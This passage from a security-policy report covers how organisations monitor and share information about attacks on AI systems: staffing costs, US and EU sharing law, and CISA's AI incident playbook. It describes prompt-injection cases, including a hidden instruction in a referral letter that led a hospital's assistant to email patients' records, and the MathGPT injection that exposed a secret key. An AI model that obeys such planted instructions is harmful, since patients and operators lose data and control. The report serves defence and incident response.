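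Outside monitoring is cheaper because the same analysts watch many customers. LRQA's *G-Cloud 14 SOC-as-a-Service Pricing* (2024), a price list for British public bodies, bases the price on the number of log entries per second and includes three years of log storage. On AWS Marketplace, *Arctic Wolf Managed Detection and Response (MDR)* has a fixed price for up to 100 users, with larger customers negotiating theirs, and *Deepwatch Managed Security Services* is priced by the volume of logs. AWS Marketplace also sells intelligence subscriptions, including *Recorded Future Intelligence Platform* and *Group-IB Threat Intelligence*.

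| Arrangement | Yearly price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff | $645,900 | One post at all hours, at the US median wage |
| Arctic Wolf monitoring | $44,000 | Up to 100 users |
| LRQA monitoring | £43,065 to £302,595 | 50 to 2,500 log entries per second; set-up and tax are extra |
| Deepwatch monitoring | $245,198 | 50 gigabytes of logs a day |
| Recorded Future intelligence | $93,750 | Two users; one third of the price of a three-year contract |
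| Group-IB intelligence | $610,000 | List price; the buyer negotiates the contents |

The subscriptions and the monitoring services meet different needs, so one cannot replace the other. A bank that buys only a subscription receives information about attackers, but still has nobody watching its own alarms overnight.

Adding the assistant to a monitoring contract should cost little. If it handles 10,000 prompts a day and each produces ten log entries, that is just over one entry per second, about 2% of the volume covered by LRQA's smallest package. Making sure that someone looks at those entries is harder. Arctic Wolf's listing covers monitoring of networks, computers and cloud services, and a customer should ask whether that includes an assistant's tool calls. LRQA's price includes a workshop to design alarms for the customer, where the hospital group could ask for one based on the behaviour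 it recorded after the attack.

### How each arrangement fails

An in-house team can have software that detects attacks quickly but too few people to respond. ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), a statement by the UK's data protection regulator, describes a March 2023 attack on a large outsourcing company. The same kind of team would handle an alert about an AI assistant, though this attack was not on an AI system. Capita's software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes of an employee downloading a malicious file. Capita aimed to respond to such alerts within an hour, but took 58 hours to isolate the computer. The attackers eventually stole data about 6.6 million people.

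Capita had one analyst per shift, although three would be typical for a company of its size, according to the ICO's penalty notice. It had answered fewer than 30% of its high-priority alerts on time in every month since November 2022. The rise in alerts in March can't be the main explanation, because Capita's record was worse in December and January, when it had fewer. The attackers needed a little over four hours to take over an administrator's account, and the ICO concluded that a response within that time would probably have contained them. Keeping three analysts on every shift takes about 15 employees, or $1.9 million a year at the American median wage, which few hospitals would spend to protect an AI assistant.

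Capita had also received warnings that it didn't act on. Authorised test attacks had exposed its weak control of administrator accounts three times between August 2022 and February 2023, but the findings stayed within individual business units. Intelligence reports can also go unused if they arrive in a mailbox that the assistant's developers never open. Each report should go to a named person who records what the group decided to do about it.

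Outsourcing can move the staffing problem to a supplier. Capita sold security monitoring to other organisations too, and told the ICO that some of its client contracts specified no response time. The ICO found that 16 other services published response times for high-priority alerts. These ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour.

That range would have made a large difference on 9 November. The assistant sent its 40 emails about four minutes apart. If an alarm had gone off at the first email and an analyst had stopped the assistant 15 minutes later, the gang would have received about 400 patients' records. After an hour it would have had about 1,600, and after four hours all 4,000. The losses at the shorter response times could have been higher, since a supplier may count its response time from when an analyst opens the alert, not from when the alarm goes off.

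An automatic limit would have been faster than any of these services. If the mail system had allowed two messages an hour to a new address and held the rest, the gang would have received only 200 records, even with nobody awake. The hospital group should set such limits before it pays for faster analysts. It should also let the outside analysts pause the assistant themselves. Capita's analysts, by the company's account, couldn't remove the infected laptop from the network immediately and had to file a request.

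Outside analysts may respond quickly but misjudge the alert because they don't know the AI system. They might mistake the theft for a batch of referrals, or switch off the assistant whenever a patient changes doctor. In a review on AWS Marketplace, one customer praised Arctic Wolf for passing on only the incidents that need attention. This saves a lot of time, but a customer who never sees the discarded alerts can't tell whether one of them was an attack. The hospital group could ask for twenty discarded alerts about the assistant each month and have its own staff check them.

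The operator should also give the service a short written procedure that explains what the assistant may do, what it never does and whom to call. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked procedures for responding to AI incidents third for cost-effectiveness and systems for sharing threat intelligence sixth.

Relying on the model provider is the cheapest option but the least reliable. The provider may not recognise the attack, or may send its warning to an employee who has left. Because activity on a stolen key appears under the owner's name, the provider might also suspend the hospital group's account for something the group didn't do. Using separate keys for the assistant and the developers' experiments would make it easier to cancel the developers' key without cutting off patients.

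### Three recommended divisions

If a small firm's chatbot only answers questions from a product manual, one employee can look after the chatbot in a few hours a week by keeping its logs, setting a spending cap and reading free warnings. An intelligence subscription at $93,750 would cost more than twice as much as Arctic Wolf's monitoring of the whole company, and probably wouldn't change any decisions about the chatbot. Monitoring may be worth buying to protect the firm's other systems, and if the firm buys it, the service should cover the chatbot's logs too. If the firm lets the chatbot issue refunds or open customers' accounts, it should pay a specialist to review the design and make sure somebody can stop the chatbot at any hour.

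A hospital or bank should keep judgement and authority in-house and pay an outside service to monitor its systems at night. The hospital group could assign half of one analyst's time, which costs $64,590 at the American median, and buy an LRQA package covering 500 log entries per second for £107,295. At $1.30 to the pound, the total is about $204,000 a year, less than a third of the cost of five analysts. The four members of the security team could take turns being on call, so that the outside analysts can wake somebody who knows the assistant. The group can test the arrangement by sending the assistant a harmless letter with a hidden instruction at eleven at night and timing how long somebody takes to stop it. It should pay for a threat intelligence feed only later, and only if a trial justifies it.

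A large bank that already has analysts on every shift would probably do better to train them to understand the assistant than to hire a second team outside. If a hospital can't lawfully send patients' text to a monitoring company, it can keep the text in-house and send only the times, tools and destinations of the assistant's actions. If alarms wake the on-call staff most nights, the hospital should first fix the alarms and then consider staffing a night post of its own.

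A model developer that serves customers should do most of the work itself, because no vendor has access to its traffic. Anthropic linked more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to one campaign to copy Claude's reasoning. At the peak, the accounts made nearly three million exchanges a day. Only a company that could compare those accounts had much chance of recognizing them as one operation. Developers still need vendors to watch the markets where criminals sell stolen keys. They also need help from governments. Gekker and colleagues argue that leading AI companies face state threats that no single company can handle. A developer that only publishes its models for others to run has no customer traffic to watch, so it should instead spend its money on protecting its training data, its unreleased models and the accounts from which it publishes.

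## Checking what may lawfully be shared

The hospital group's record of the attack on 9 November could help other hospitals, but the group might break a law or a contract by sending it to them. The most obvious risk is disclosing patients' names. The record might also reveal something the model provider told the group in confidence, or describe mistakes that someone suing the group could use against it. A US law removes some of these risks for companies that share threat intelligence. The EU has no law that protects them as broadly, so a German operator has to check data protection law, professional secrecy and its contracts separately.

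### What the 2015 Act protects

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as a rule for detecting an attack, with each other and with the federal government. Sharing under it is voluntary. The 2015 Act is the first title of a longer law, the *Cybersecurity Act of 2015*. Journalists often call the 2015 Act "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA.

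A company that follows the Act's rules is immune from lawsuits over the sharing itself. Suppose an American clinic warns others about a mailbox that received stolen records, but the mailbox belongs to an innocent person whose account the thieves had hijacked. A court should dismiss that person's lawsuit over the warning. The immunity doesn't cover the breach, so a patient could still sue the clinic for letting the records leak. If the clinic sends the warning to the federal government, it must also use an approved channel to be immune.

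The Act also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators, and the U.S. Code extends the exemption to helping each other investigate or stop an attack. Two competing AI companies can therefore compare the network addresses behind an attack on both of them. They can't use the exchange to agree on prices, divide up customers or swap customer lists, because the Act leaves the bans on these in place.

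Giving an indicator to the federal government doesn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. The Act has no such rule for sharing with another company, so an operator should keep its lawyers' analysis out of anything it sends to peers. Indicators shared under the Act are exempt from federal and state public-records requests. Regulators can't use them to take enforcement action over the sender's lawful activities, but they can draw on them when writing cybersecurity rules. A regulator may still learn the same facts another way, such as from a legally required report.

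To get these protections, a company must share for a cybersecurity purpose, guard the indicators it holds against unauthorised access and respect any limits the sender has set. It must also remove personal information that it knows to be about a specific person and that is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. A Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), describes this duty more broadly, saying simply that companies must remove personally identifiable information.

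Under guidance from CISA (2024) and the Justice Department, an organisation sharing a phishing email can include the sender's address, the text and the attached malware, but should normally remove the names and addresses of the people it targeted. By the same reasoning, an American hospital that received the referral letter could share the attacker's email address but not the patients' names. The name of a real cardiologist whom the attacker impersonated is a harder case. Sharing it may help others recognise the letter, but only if the attacker keeps using that name.

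### Whether information about AI counts

The U.S. Code defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as "a method of defeating a security control or exploitation of a security vulnerability", the harm an incident caused, or any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat that may lawfully be disclosed. A cybersecurity threat is an action that could lead to an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system or the information in it, whether by exposing, altering or disabling it or otherwise weakening its security. This definition excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service.

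This definition does not mention AI. CISA's 2025 playbook on AI incidents says that the Act protects information about AI only if it meets the definition, which leaves companies to judge each case.

| Information | Probably covered? | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a model file that installs malicious software | Yes | Follows directly from the text |
| Prompt injection that steals data | Yes | Strong inference |
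| Prompt that only gets a model to write forbidden text | No | Inference, with respectable arguments against it |
| A model's unexplained misbehaviour | Only if it looks like a security weakness | Uncertain, and dependent on the facts |

The hash is easy to assess because the file is ordinary malware in an unusual container. The answer would be slightly less certain if the file were harmful only because somebody had trained a hidden response into its weights, but that is also an effort to damage a system's integrity.

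The injection in the attack on the hospital group made the assistant use permissions it already had, so a lawyer could argue that the attacker defeated no security control. The definition also covers tricking a user with legitimate access into helping an attacker, but it's unclear whether an AI assistant is a "user". Neither point should matter much, because the attacker plainly made an unauthorised effort to breach the confidentiality of patients' records, and the hidden instruction is an attribute of that threat.

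A prompt that persuades a chatbot to write a forbidden drug recipe breaks the provider's rules, but it doesn't expose, alter or disable any system. The model's refusals protect the public more than the computer, so it is hard to justify calling them a security control. Calling them one is more reasonable if the forbidden text is another customer's data. It may also be reasonable if the same trick would make an assistant with access to email ignore its restrictions, and a company that has tested this should say so when it shares the prompt.

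Misbehaviour is the least certain case because nobody knows yet whether an attacker was involved. The definition covers some of these cases because it includes "anomalous activity that appears to indicate the existence of a security vulnerability". Sending a record to a stranger for no visible reason may well qualify, while inventing a clinic's opening hours almost certainly doesn't. The operator should write down at the time why it suspected a vulnerability, because an explanation first given in court will be less convincing.

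Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which member companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says there is a good argument that the law's existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add others, for instance for distillation attacks. A company may still share information that falls outside the definitions, but without the Act's protection.

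### Lapses, extensions and the argument over renewal

Congress passed the Act for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. A funding law enacted on 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. It then lapsed again until President Trump signed another extension on 3 February (CNAS, 2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that this extension applied from the original expiry date, so it also covered sharing during the gaps. Companies that shared information in October 2025 couldn't have known that it would be covered. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the next short extension, to 11 December 2026.

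Congress is considering another extension. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reports that the funding bill released in the House on 8 December would extend the Act, presumably to 19 March 2027, when most of the bill's funding ends. The House passed the bill the next day by 344 votes to 74. The Senate was then still working on its own larger package, according to Freking (2026), in *The House passes a short-term government funding bill*. The Act will lapse for a third time unless an extension becomes law by the end of 11 December, so an American operator should check its status before relying on it.

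Industry wants these short extensions to end. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a letter of 1 November in which 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years in the annual defence bill. The groups argue that defenders have to share faster because AI systems can now find and exploit weaknesses at machine speed, and that companies share quickly only when they are sure of the law. The Trump administration also wants a straightforward extension. The House version of the defence bill contains the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version doesn't.

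The main obstacle to a long renewal is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul told Roll Call that he would support one if Congress adopted his amendment barring the government from restricting speech, for example by sending the FBI to threaten social media companies. He objects to how the agency CISA dealt with those companies under President Biden, whose administration denied limiting free speech. As Paul describes it, the amendment would not change how companies exchange indicators. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the Act with the agency.

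The evidence for the industry's argument is weaker than its letter suggests. Before the first lapse, Daniel (2025) warned in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* of a considerable blow to cybersecurity. A year later he told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. According to the email company Paubox, Errol Weiss, security chief of the health sector's sharing body, Health-ISAC, said the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members. Both men favour renewal, which makes their accounts more believable.

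Both described groups whose members already trusted each other, and the lapses were short. Operators of AI systems are more likely to be newcomers, with lawyers who haven't approved this kind of sharing before. The case for a long renewal is therefore probably stronger for them than for established ISAC members.

A ten-year renewal of the current text would also leave AI out of the definitions unless Congress amended them later. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal that gives lawmakers time to update them. Paul's position will matter less from 3 January, when the Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to take over the committee. She co-sponsored a bill by Peters to extend the Act unchanged for ten years.

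### What remains if the Act lapses

Indicators that companies shared while the Act was in force stay protected under an exception in the Act. PolicyRisk's *§1501 Definitions* (2026) notes that the definition of an indicator is now in section 650 of the same title of the U.S. Code, which doesn't expire with the Act. The Congressional Research Service thinks CISA's automated system for exchanging indicators might continue too, because the government began building it under other powers.

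New sharing would lose the immunity from lawsuits, the antitrust exemption and the Act's own exemption from public-records requests. Other laws would fill part of the gap. Privilege and trade secret law would still apply, although companies would have to be more careful not to waive either. Federal public-records law exempts confidential business information, and a 2002 law protects some information about critical infrastructure that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, but their policy statement doesn't stop a competitor from suing.

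The Congressional Research Service warns that without the Act, the market for security services and the exchange of threat information between companies "may collapse". Neither Daniel nor Weiss saw anything like that during the lapses. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advises re-examining each sharing relationship. An operator could reasonably keep sending hashes and descriptions of techniques, which carry little legal risk, but ask a lawyer before sending anything that names a person or accuses a company.

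### ANCHOR-CI and the dispute over liability

American companies also discuss threats with officials in meetings, which can cover much more than indicators. For nearly two decades they did so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished it in March 2025. The oil and gas industry responded by withholding the findings of its cyber working group until the government restored legal protection, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

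The department announced a replacement on 1 July 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). The official notice, summarised in Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026), creates sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils that advise the Secretary through CISA's director. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the notice's main legal provision, which "exempts ANCHOR-CI from The Federal Advisory Committee Act", a law that normally requires advisory bodies to meet in public. The CIPAC charter published by CISA (2023) contains the same exemption, although CyberScoop presents the treatment of meetings as a key difference between ANCHOR-CI and CIPAC.

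People disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* argues that CIPAC protected participants from liability, which let executives discuss incidents without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble, and that the new notice omits this protection. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* raises the same concern. But FDD states that ANCHOR-CI preserves the protections.

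FDD and the two ISACs may be using "protection" for different things. The exemption keeps reporters and the public out of a meeting, but it doesn't stop anyone from suing a participant over what was said there. The CIPAC charter relies on section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the Secretary exempt a committee from the open-meetings law but not grant immunity from lawsuits. If that is right, FDD is correct that the exemption survives, and the two ISACs are correct that the notice contains no liability shield. CIPAC's shield may have rested more on habit and trust than on law. This is an inference, and a court might see it differently.

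Companies should therefore assume that the 2015 Act protects an indicator they share at an ANCHOR-CI meeting only if it meets the Act's conditions, and that a frank account of their own failures may have no protection. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* points out that the notice leaves much of the procedure for meetings and record-keeping to future bylaws. Before speaking, a participant should ask who keeps the minutes and whether its regulator is present.

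### European data protection, confidentiality and contracts

The German hospital group must still comply with European law, regardless of these American rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, including the attacker. A mailbox address or a network address can be personal data, so the group needs a legal basis for sharing it. Under the GDPR's preamble, network security counts as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. This basis fits the sharing of the attacker's mailbox address well. A publicly owned hospital may need a different one, because public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests when carrying out their official tasks.

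Health data has stricter rules. The group would need one of the exceptions listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, and network security isn't among them. German criminal law also punishes doctors and their staff for revealing patients' secrets without authority, and the fact that somebody is a patient can itself be a secret. A description such as "an 83-year-old from a North Sea island with a rare heart defect" could identify a patient as surely as a name.

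Replacing names with codes helps, but the coded data remains personal data for the group as long as the group can reverse the codes. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the same data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The group shouldn't rely on that ruling when sharing with a neighbouring hospital, which may treat the same patients. Sending personal data to an American recipient requires a further legal basis, so it is simplest to send none except the attacker's own traces.

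EU competition law has no exemption like the one in the 2015 Act. Hospitals that exchange technical details of an attack run little legal risk, but they should leave out prices and purchasing plans.

Contracts can restrict sharing even when the law allows it. A model provider's terms may treat its security notices, its advice on an unfixed weakness or the model's reasoning as confidential. American operators have the same problem, because the 2015 Act expressly leaves existing contracts in force. Before any attack, the hospital group should ask the provider for written permission to tell other operators and the authorities which model it used and what the model read and did. The provider might fairly ask for a few days to fix a weakness before other customers hear about it, but it shouldn't be able to block reports that the law requires.

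An operator that runs assistants for other businesses also owes those customers confidentiality. It can usually describe a victim as "a mid-sized insurer" without making the warning less useful, but that description might still identify the victim if only two insurers in the country use such an assistant.

### Removing personal data from a prompt

Personal data is harder to remove from prompts than from lists of addresses, because prompts mix it with the text of the attack. On 9 November, the assistant's prompts contained the false patient's message, the letter, the hidden passage and then the records the assistant had retrieved. The hospital group could prepare a version to share as follows.

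1. **Save the original.** Store the letter and the full log unchanged, restrict who can open them, and work on a copy.
2. **Cut whole sections before editing words.** Delete earlier messages, retrieved records and anything else that another defender doesn't need. The letter's outline, the hidden instruction and the order of the assistant's actions should remain.
3. **Sort the remaining names and addresses by owner.** Keep the attacker's, after checking as far as possible that they don't belong to an innocent person with a hijacked account. Replace everyone else's.
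4. **Use labels that preserve each person's role.** PATIENT-A should be the same person throughout. A hash of a name is a poor label, because anyone can hash a list of likely names and compare the results.
5. **Blur details that identify someone in combination.** An exact age, a village and a rare diagnosis can become "an older patient with a heart condition".
6. **Preserve the form of the attack.** Keep the language, the invisible characters and the colour and position of the hidden text, since a detector may depend on them. Build a new file, because black boxes can leave the text underneath readable and the old file's properties may contain names.
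7. **Test the result.** Run it on an isolated copy of the assistant with invented records and no working email. If the attack no longer succeeds, one of the replaced details probably mattered, and an invented name may work better than a label.
8. **Have somebody else try to identify the people in it.** A colleague who didn't edit the text should try with a search engine before the data protection officer approves it.

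Software can speed up the search for names. If the software uses a language model, it should have no access to email or patients' records, because the hidden passage could work on that model too.

If the attacker had used the names of a real patient, a real cardiologist and the head of the records office, the shared version would change as follows.

| In the original | In the shared version |
|---|---|
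| Name of the patient whom the sender impersonated | PATIENT-A |
| Cardiologist's name and practice | An invented name and practice, marked as invented |
| Head of the records office, named in the fake request | STAFF-A |
| Instruction to send the records in batches and keep quiet about it | The same words |
| The attacker's outside mailbox | The same address, written so that nobody can click on it |
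| Retrieved records of 4,000 patients | "40 emails, each with 100 patients' records" |
| Time of the first record search | 23:12, unchanged |

The group should send this version only to recipients who need the exact wording, such as the model provider. Some attacks no longer work once they are cleaned. If a letter had fooled the assistant by citing a real patient's treatment history in detail, removing the history would remove the attack, so the group should share only a description of how the attack worked.

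## Sharing voluntarily with a national cyber agency

A national cyber agency can do more with the hospital group's record than the group can, because it can compare the attack with reports from other victims, warn organisations the group doesn't know about and sometimes send specialists to help. The most detailed public instructions for reporting an attack on an AI system are in the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which the American agency CISA published in January 2025. The hospital group would report to Germany's own agency, but it can use the playbook's checklists to write its report.

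### CISA's playbook, step by step

CISA produced the playbook, which is voluntary, through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies, other American agencies and foreign governments.

The playbook encourages companies to share information before an incident occurs, including malicious activity they have noticed, wider trends, security assessments and research they are about to publish. For example, a company could report a referral letter containing a hidden instruction, even though a filter caught it and it did no harm. Sharing research early means CISA can have a warning ready by the day of publication, when imitators learn about the new technique.

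In the handling checklist, the sender chooses a Traffic Light Protocol label and states any other limits on what CISA may do with the material. One label may not be enough if parts of the material need different limits. The hospital group, for example, might want every hospital to hear about the technique but nobody outside the agency to know which model it rents. It could send two documents, a TLP:GREEN description of the attack and a TLP:AMBER+STRICT description of its own system.

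The incident checklist begins with standard questions, such as what happened, how the company noticed and what it has done so far. The AI-specific questions cover the affected model, the data and software around it, the inputs and outputs that show the attack, and the techniques involved. The hospital group's record, written after 9 November, already contains most of the answers.

A company can also ask CISA to share its information without attribution, so that other recipients learn about the attack but not who reported it. CISA still knows who sent the report and can ask follow-up questions, which it couldn't do with an anonymous tip.

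After receiving a report, CISA may check it against other information, add context, pass it to partners, notify other victims and advise the sender. CISA does not promise to do any of this, and the playbook sets no deadline for a useful answer.

Two exercises in 2024, with about 150 participants in all, shaped the playbook. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises explored how companies and governments would share information during an incident involving an AI system, and how companies would respond to a multi-stage attack. The second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations adopting AI. CISA's page lists the objectives but no measured results, such as how long a report took to reach somebody who could act on it. The exercises are good evidence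 that CISA consulted the playbook's intended users, but only weak evidence that it works during a real attack.

CISA appears not to have revised the playbook since January 2025. Its page on the exercises still uses an earlier title and says CISA "will incorporate lessons learned" into the document. The checklists are still useful, but CISA has lost many staff since then, so a company should check that its contacts still work there.

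### MathGPT, and the answers a renter doesn't have

The playbook includes a completed form for MathGPT, a small web application that answered mathematics questions. Language models of the time were bad at arithmetic, so MathGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn each question into Python code, then ran the code and displayed the answer.

In January 2023 a researcher typed requests into MathGPT that told its model, GPT-3, to ignore the application's instructions. The model wrote different code, which the application also ran. Some of this code revealed settings on the host machine, including the secret key MathGPT used to pay for GPT-3. Other code made the application stop responding. The researcher told the developers, who blocked some prompts and replaced the key.

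MathGPT's developers rented their model, as the hospital group does, so the case shows which answers an operator that rents its model can give. The table groups the information by subject instead of following the form's layout.

| Subject | MathGPT | Could the hospital group answer for its own attack? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Typed requests made the model write harmful code, which the application ran | Yes, from its own logs |
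| Technique | Prompt injection | Yes, with the ATLAS number |
| Model | GPT-3 | Partly: it knows the name and version it rents, but not what the provider may have changed behind them |
| Harm | Exposed a key and interrupted the service | Yes for its own patients, but not for the provider's other customers |
| Fix | Blocked some prompts and replaced the key | Yes for its own permissions, but not for the model |
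| Training data and internal design | OpenAI had the full details | No |
| The provider's record of requests | OpenAI had it | No, unless the provider hands it over |

A vulnerability can sometimes be fixed without the missing answers. MathGPT was vulnerable because it ran whatever code the model wrote, and its developers could fix that without knowing anything about GPT-3's training data. But the agency needs the provider's information to find out whether the same attack works on other customers. The group should therefore write "held by the provider, requested on 10 November" in a field it can't fill, because an empty field could mean that the answer is unknown, that the question doesn't apply or that somebody forgot.

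The MathGPT case is less useful as a guide to what a first report looks like, because the researcher knew exactly what he had typed and explained it to the developers. A hospital is more likely to start with some strange emails and several competing explanations for them.

### What comes back, and how often

An operator can hope for four kinds of help in return. The agency might warn it that attackers are targeting similar organisations. It might add facts to the operator's report (enrichment), for example that thieves used the same mailbox domain against a clinic in Austria. It might notify the operator of a break-in that the operator may not know about (victim notification). It might also give technical help, from a phone call with an analyst to a team on site.

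Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,957 reports of attacks in the year covered by its 2024 annual review, and 430 incidents needed its support. A victim's chance of getting help can't be calculated from these figures, because several reports can concern one incident and many victims need no support. The NCSC also sent 542 tailored notifications to organisations affected by an incident. Australia's agency sent more than 1,700 notifications of possible malicious activity in the year to June 2025.

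In 2023, CISA sent more than 1,200 warnings to organisations that ransomware gangs had broken into but not yet locked out of their files. Many of these warnings began with tips from researchers and security companies. The warnings are the best evidence here that voluntary sharing protects organisations, though usually not the one that shared the information.

In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reported that the number of indicators shared through CISA's automated exchange had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The main lesson for a new scheme is that volume can depend on a few large contributors. The decline doesn't show how CISA handles written reports about AI assistants, which a person has to read.

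None of these figures separates attacks on AI systems from other attacks, and no public study appears to have followed a group of AI reports to see what the senders got back. An operator can easily collect its own evidence by recording, for each report, when the agency acknowledged it, whether the reply contained anything new and whether that changed a decision. It can also start before it needs help, by reporting an injection that its filter caught. If nobody replies within a week, the operator still has time to find a better contact.

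### Who does what in the United States

CISA is still the natural first contact for most American operators whose AI systems are attacked. Three other bodies now have related tasks, so a company could easily send its report to the wrong one.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, set up its AI Security Center in 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the NSA, through the centre, and other national security bodies to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That work could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. The centre makes most sense as a contact for defence contractors and for developers whose models a foreign state might steal, while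 a hospital whose AI assistant has been misused has little reason to contact it first.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House cyber office. The clearinghouse has a narrower job than its name suggests, which is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm those found and help distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily.

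According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report, the administration had set up a group to coordinate work on AI and cybersecurity by mid-July, in response to AI models that can find large numbers of software weaknesses. Members are supposed to share what they find without duplicating one another's work. The group includes developers of open-source models, though the White House didn't say which.

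The Congressional Research Service says that the clearinghouse will centralise information on AI-related "vulnerabilities and threats". The order mentions only software vulnerabilities, so the clearinghouse may not want reports of attacks on AI systems in general. It would probably be interested in a missing permission check like the one in Ray. The letter of 9 November is a poor fit because the assistant used permissions that the hospital group had given it, and no software maker could issue a patch for that decision.

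Funding is also uncertain. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request 2027 funds for the clearinghouse.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. It is supposed to reach out to AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and the public. The other members named were Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

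The task force created three subcommittees at its first meeting, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026). They cover work with private infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Members also discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but neither discussion created any legal protection.

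Ferguson is a member of the task force, so an executive who describes a breach there may be telling the head of the FTC, which can act against companies that protect customers' data poorly. Companies therefore have reason to be careful, and the precautions for ANCHOR-CI meetings apply here too.

| What happened | Best first contact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction made an assistant leak records | CISA | Its playbook covers attacks on AI systems |
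| An AI model found a flaw in widely used software | The software's maker, then the clearinghouse | The maker has to write the patch; the clearinghouse can coordinate its release |
| A foreign state may be trying to steal a developer's model | CISA and the NSA's AI Security Center | The NSA can compare the attempt with foreign intelligence |
| A government rule discourages companies from reporting | The task force | It deals with policy and can raise the problem with other agencies |

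Talks about a separate information-sharing body for AI companies were still under way in February, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

### CISA's absence from the task force

The task force is supposed to work with companies that run power grids, hospitals and banks. CISA already has relationships with many of them but is missing from the task force's public line-up, as Geller pointed out the day after the announcement in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026) warned that the group could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

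The concern is reasonable, because a new body would have to learn which person at a utility can shut down a system and earn that person's trust. CISA could still contribute privately, so its absence from public statements doesn't prove that nobody consults it.

CISA had weakened before the task force existed. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer. An unnamed industry source said companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. That problem is a likely result of losing so many people, though one source can't show how common it is. Some experts told Axios they had doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts.

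In June, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, insisted that the agency was ready to play a leading role in carrying out the executive order, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios also reported plans to hire more than 300 people. These responses address CISA's capacity but don't explain why it has no visible place on a task force that Trump announced four months later.

*Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton is also running the White House cyber office while Kirsten Davies, the nominee for national cyber director, awaits Senate confirmation. He therefore oversees both the task force and one of the offices behind the clearinghouse, which could improve coordination between them. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead CISA.

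The practical course for an American operator is to keep reporting to CISA, since its reporting channels don't depend on task force membership. The operator should save the number of CISA's operations centre as well as the name of an individual contact, because that person may have left.

### The December memorandum

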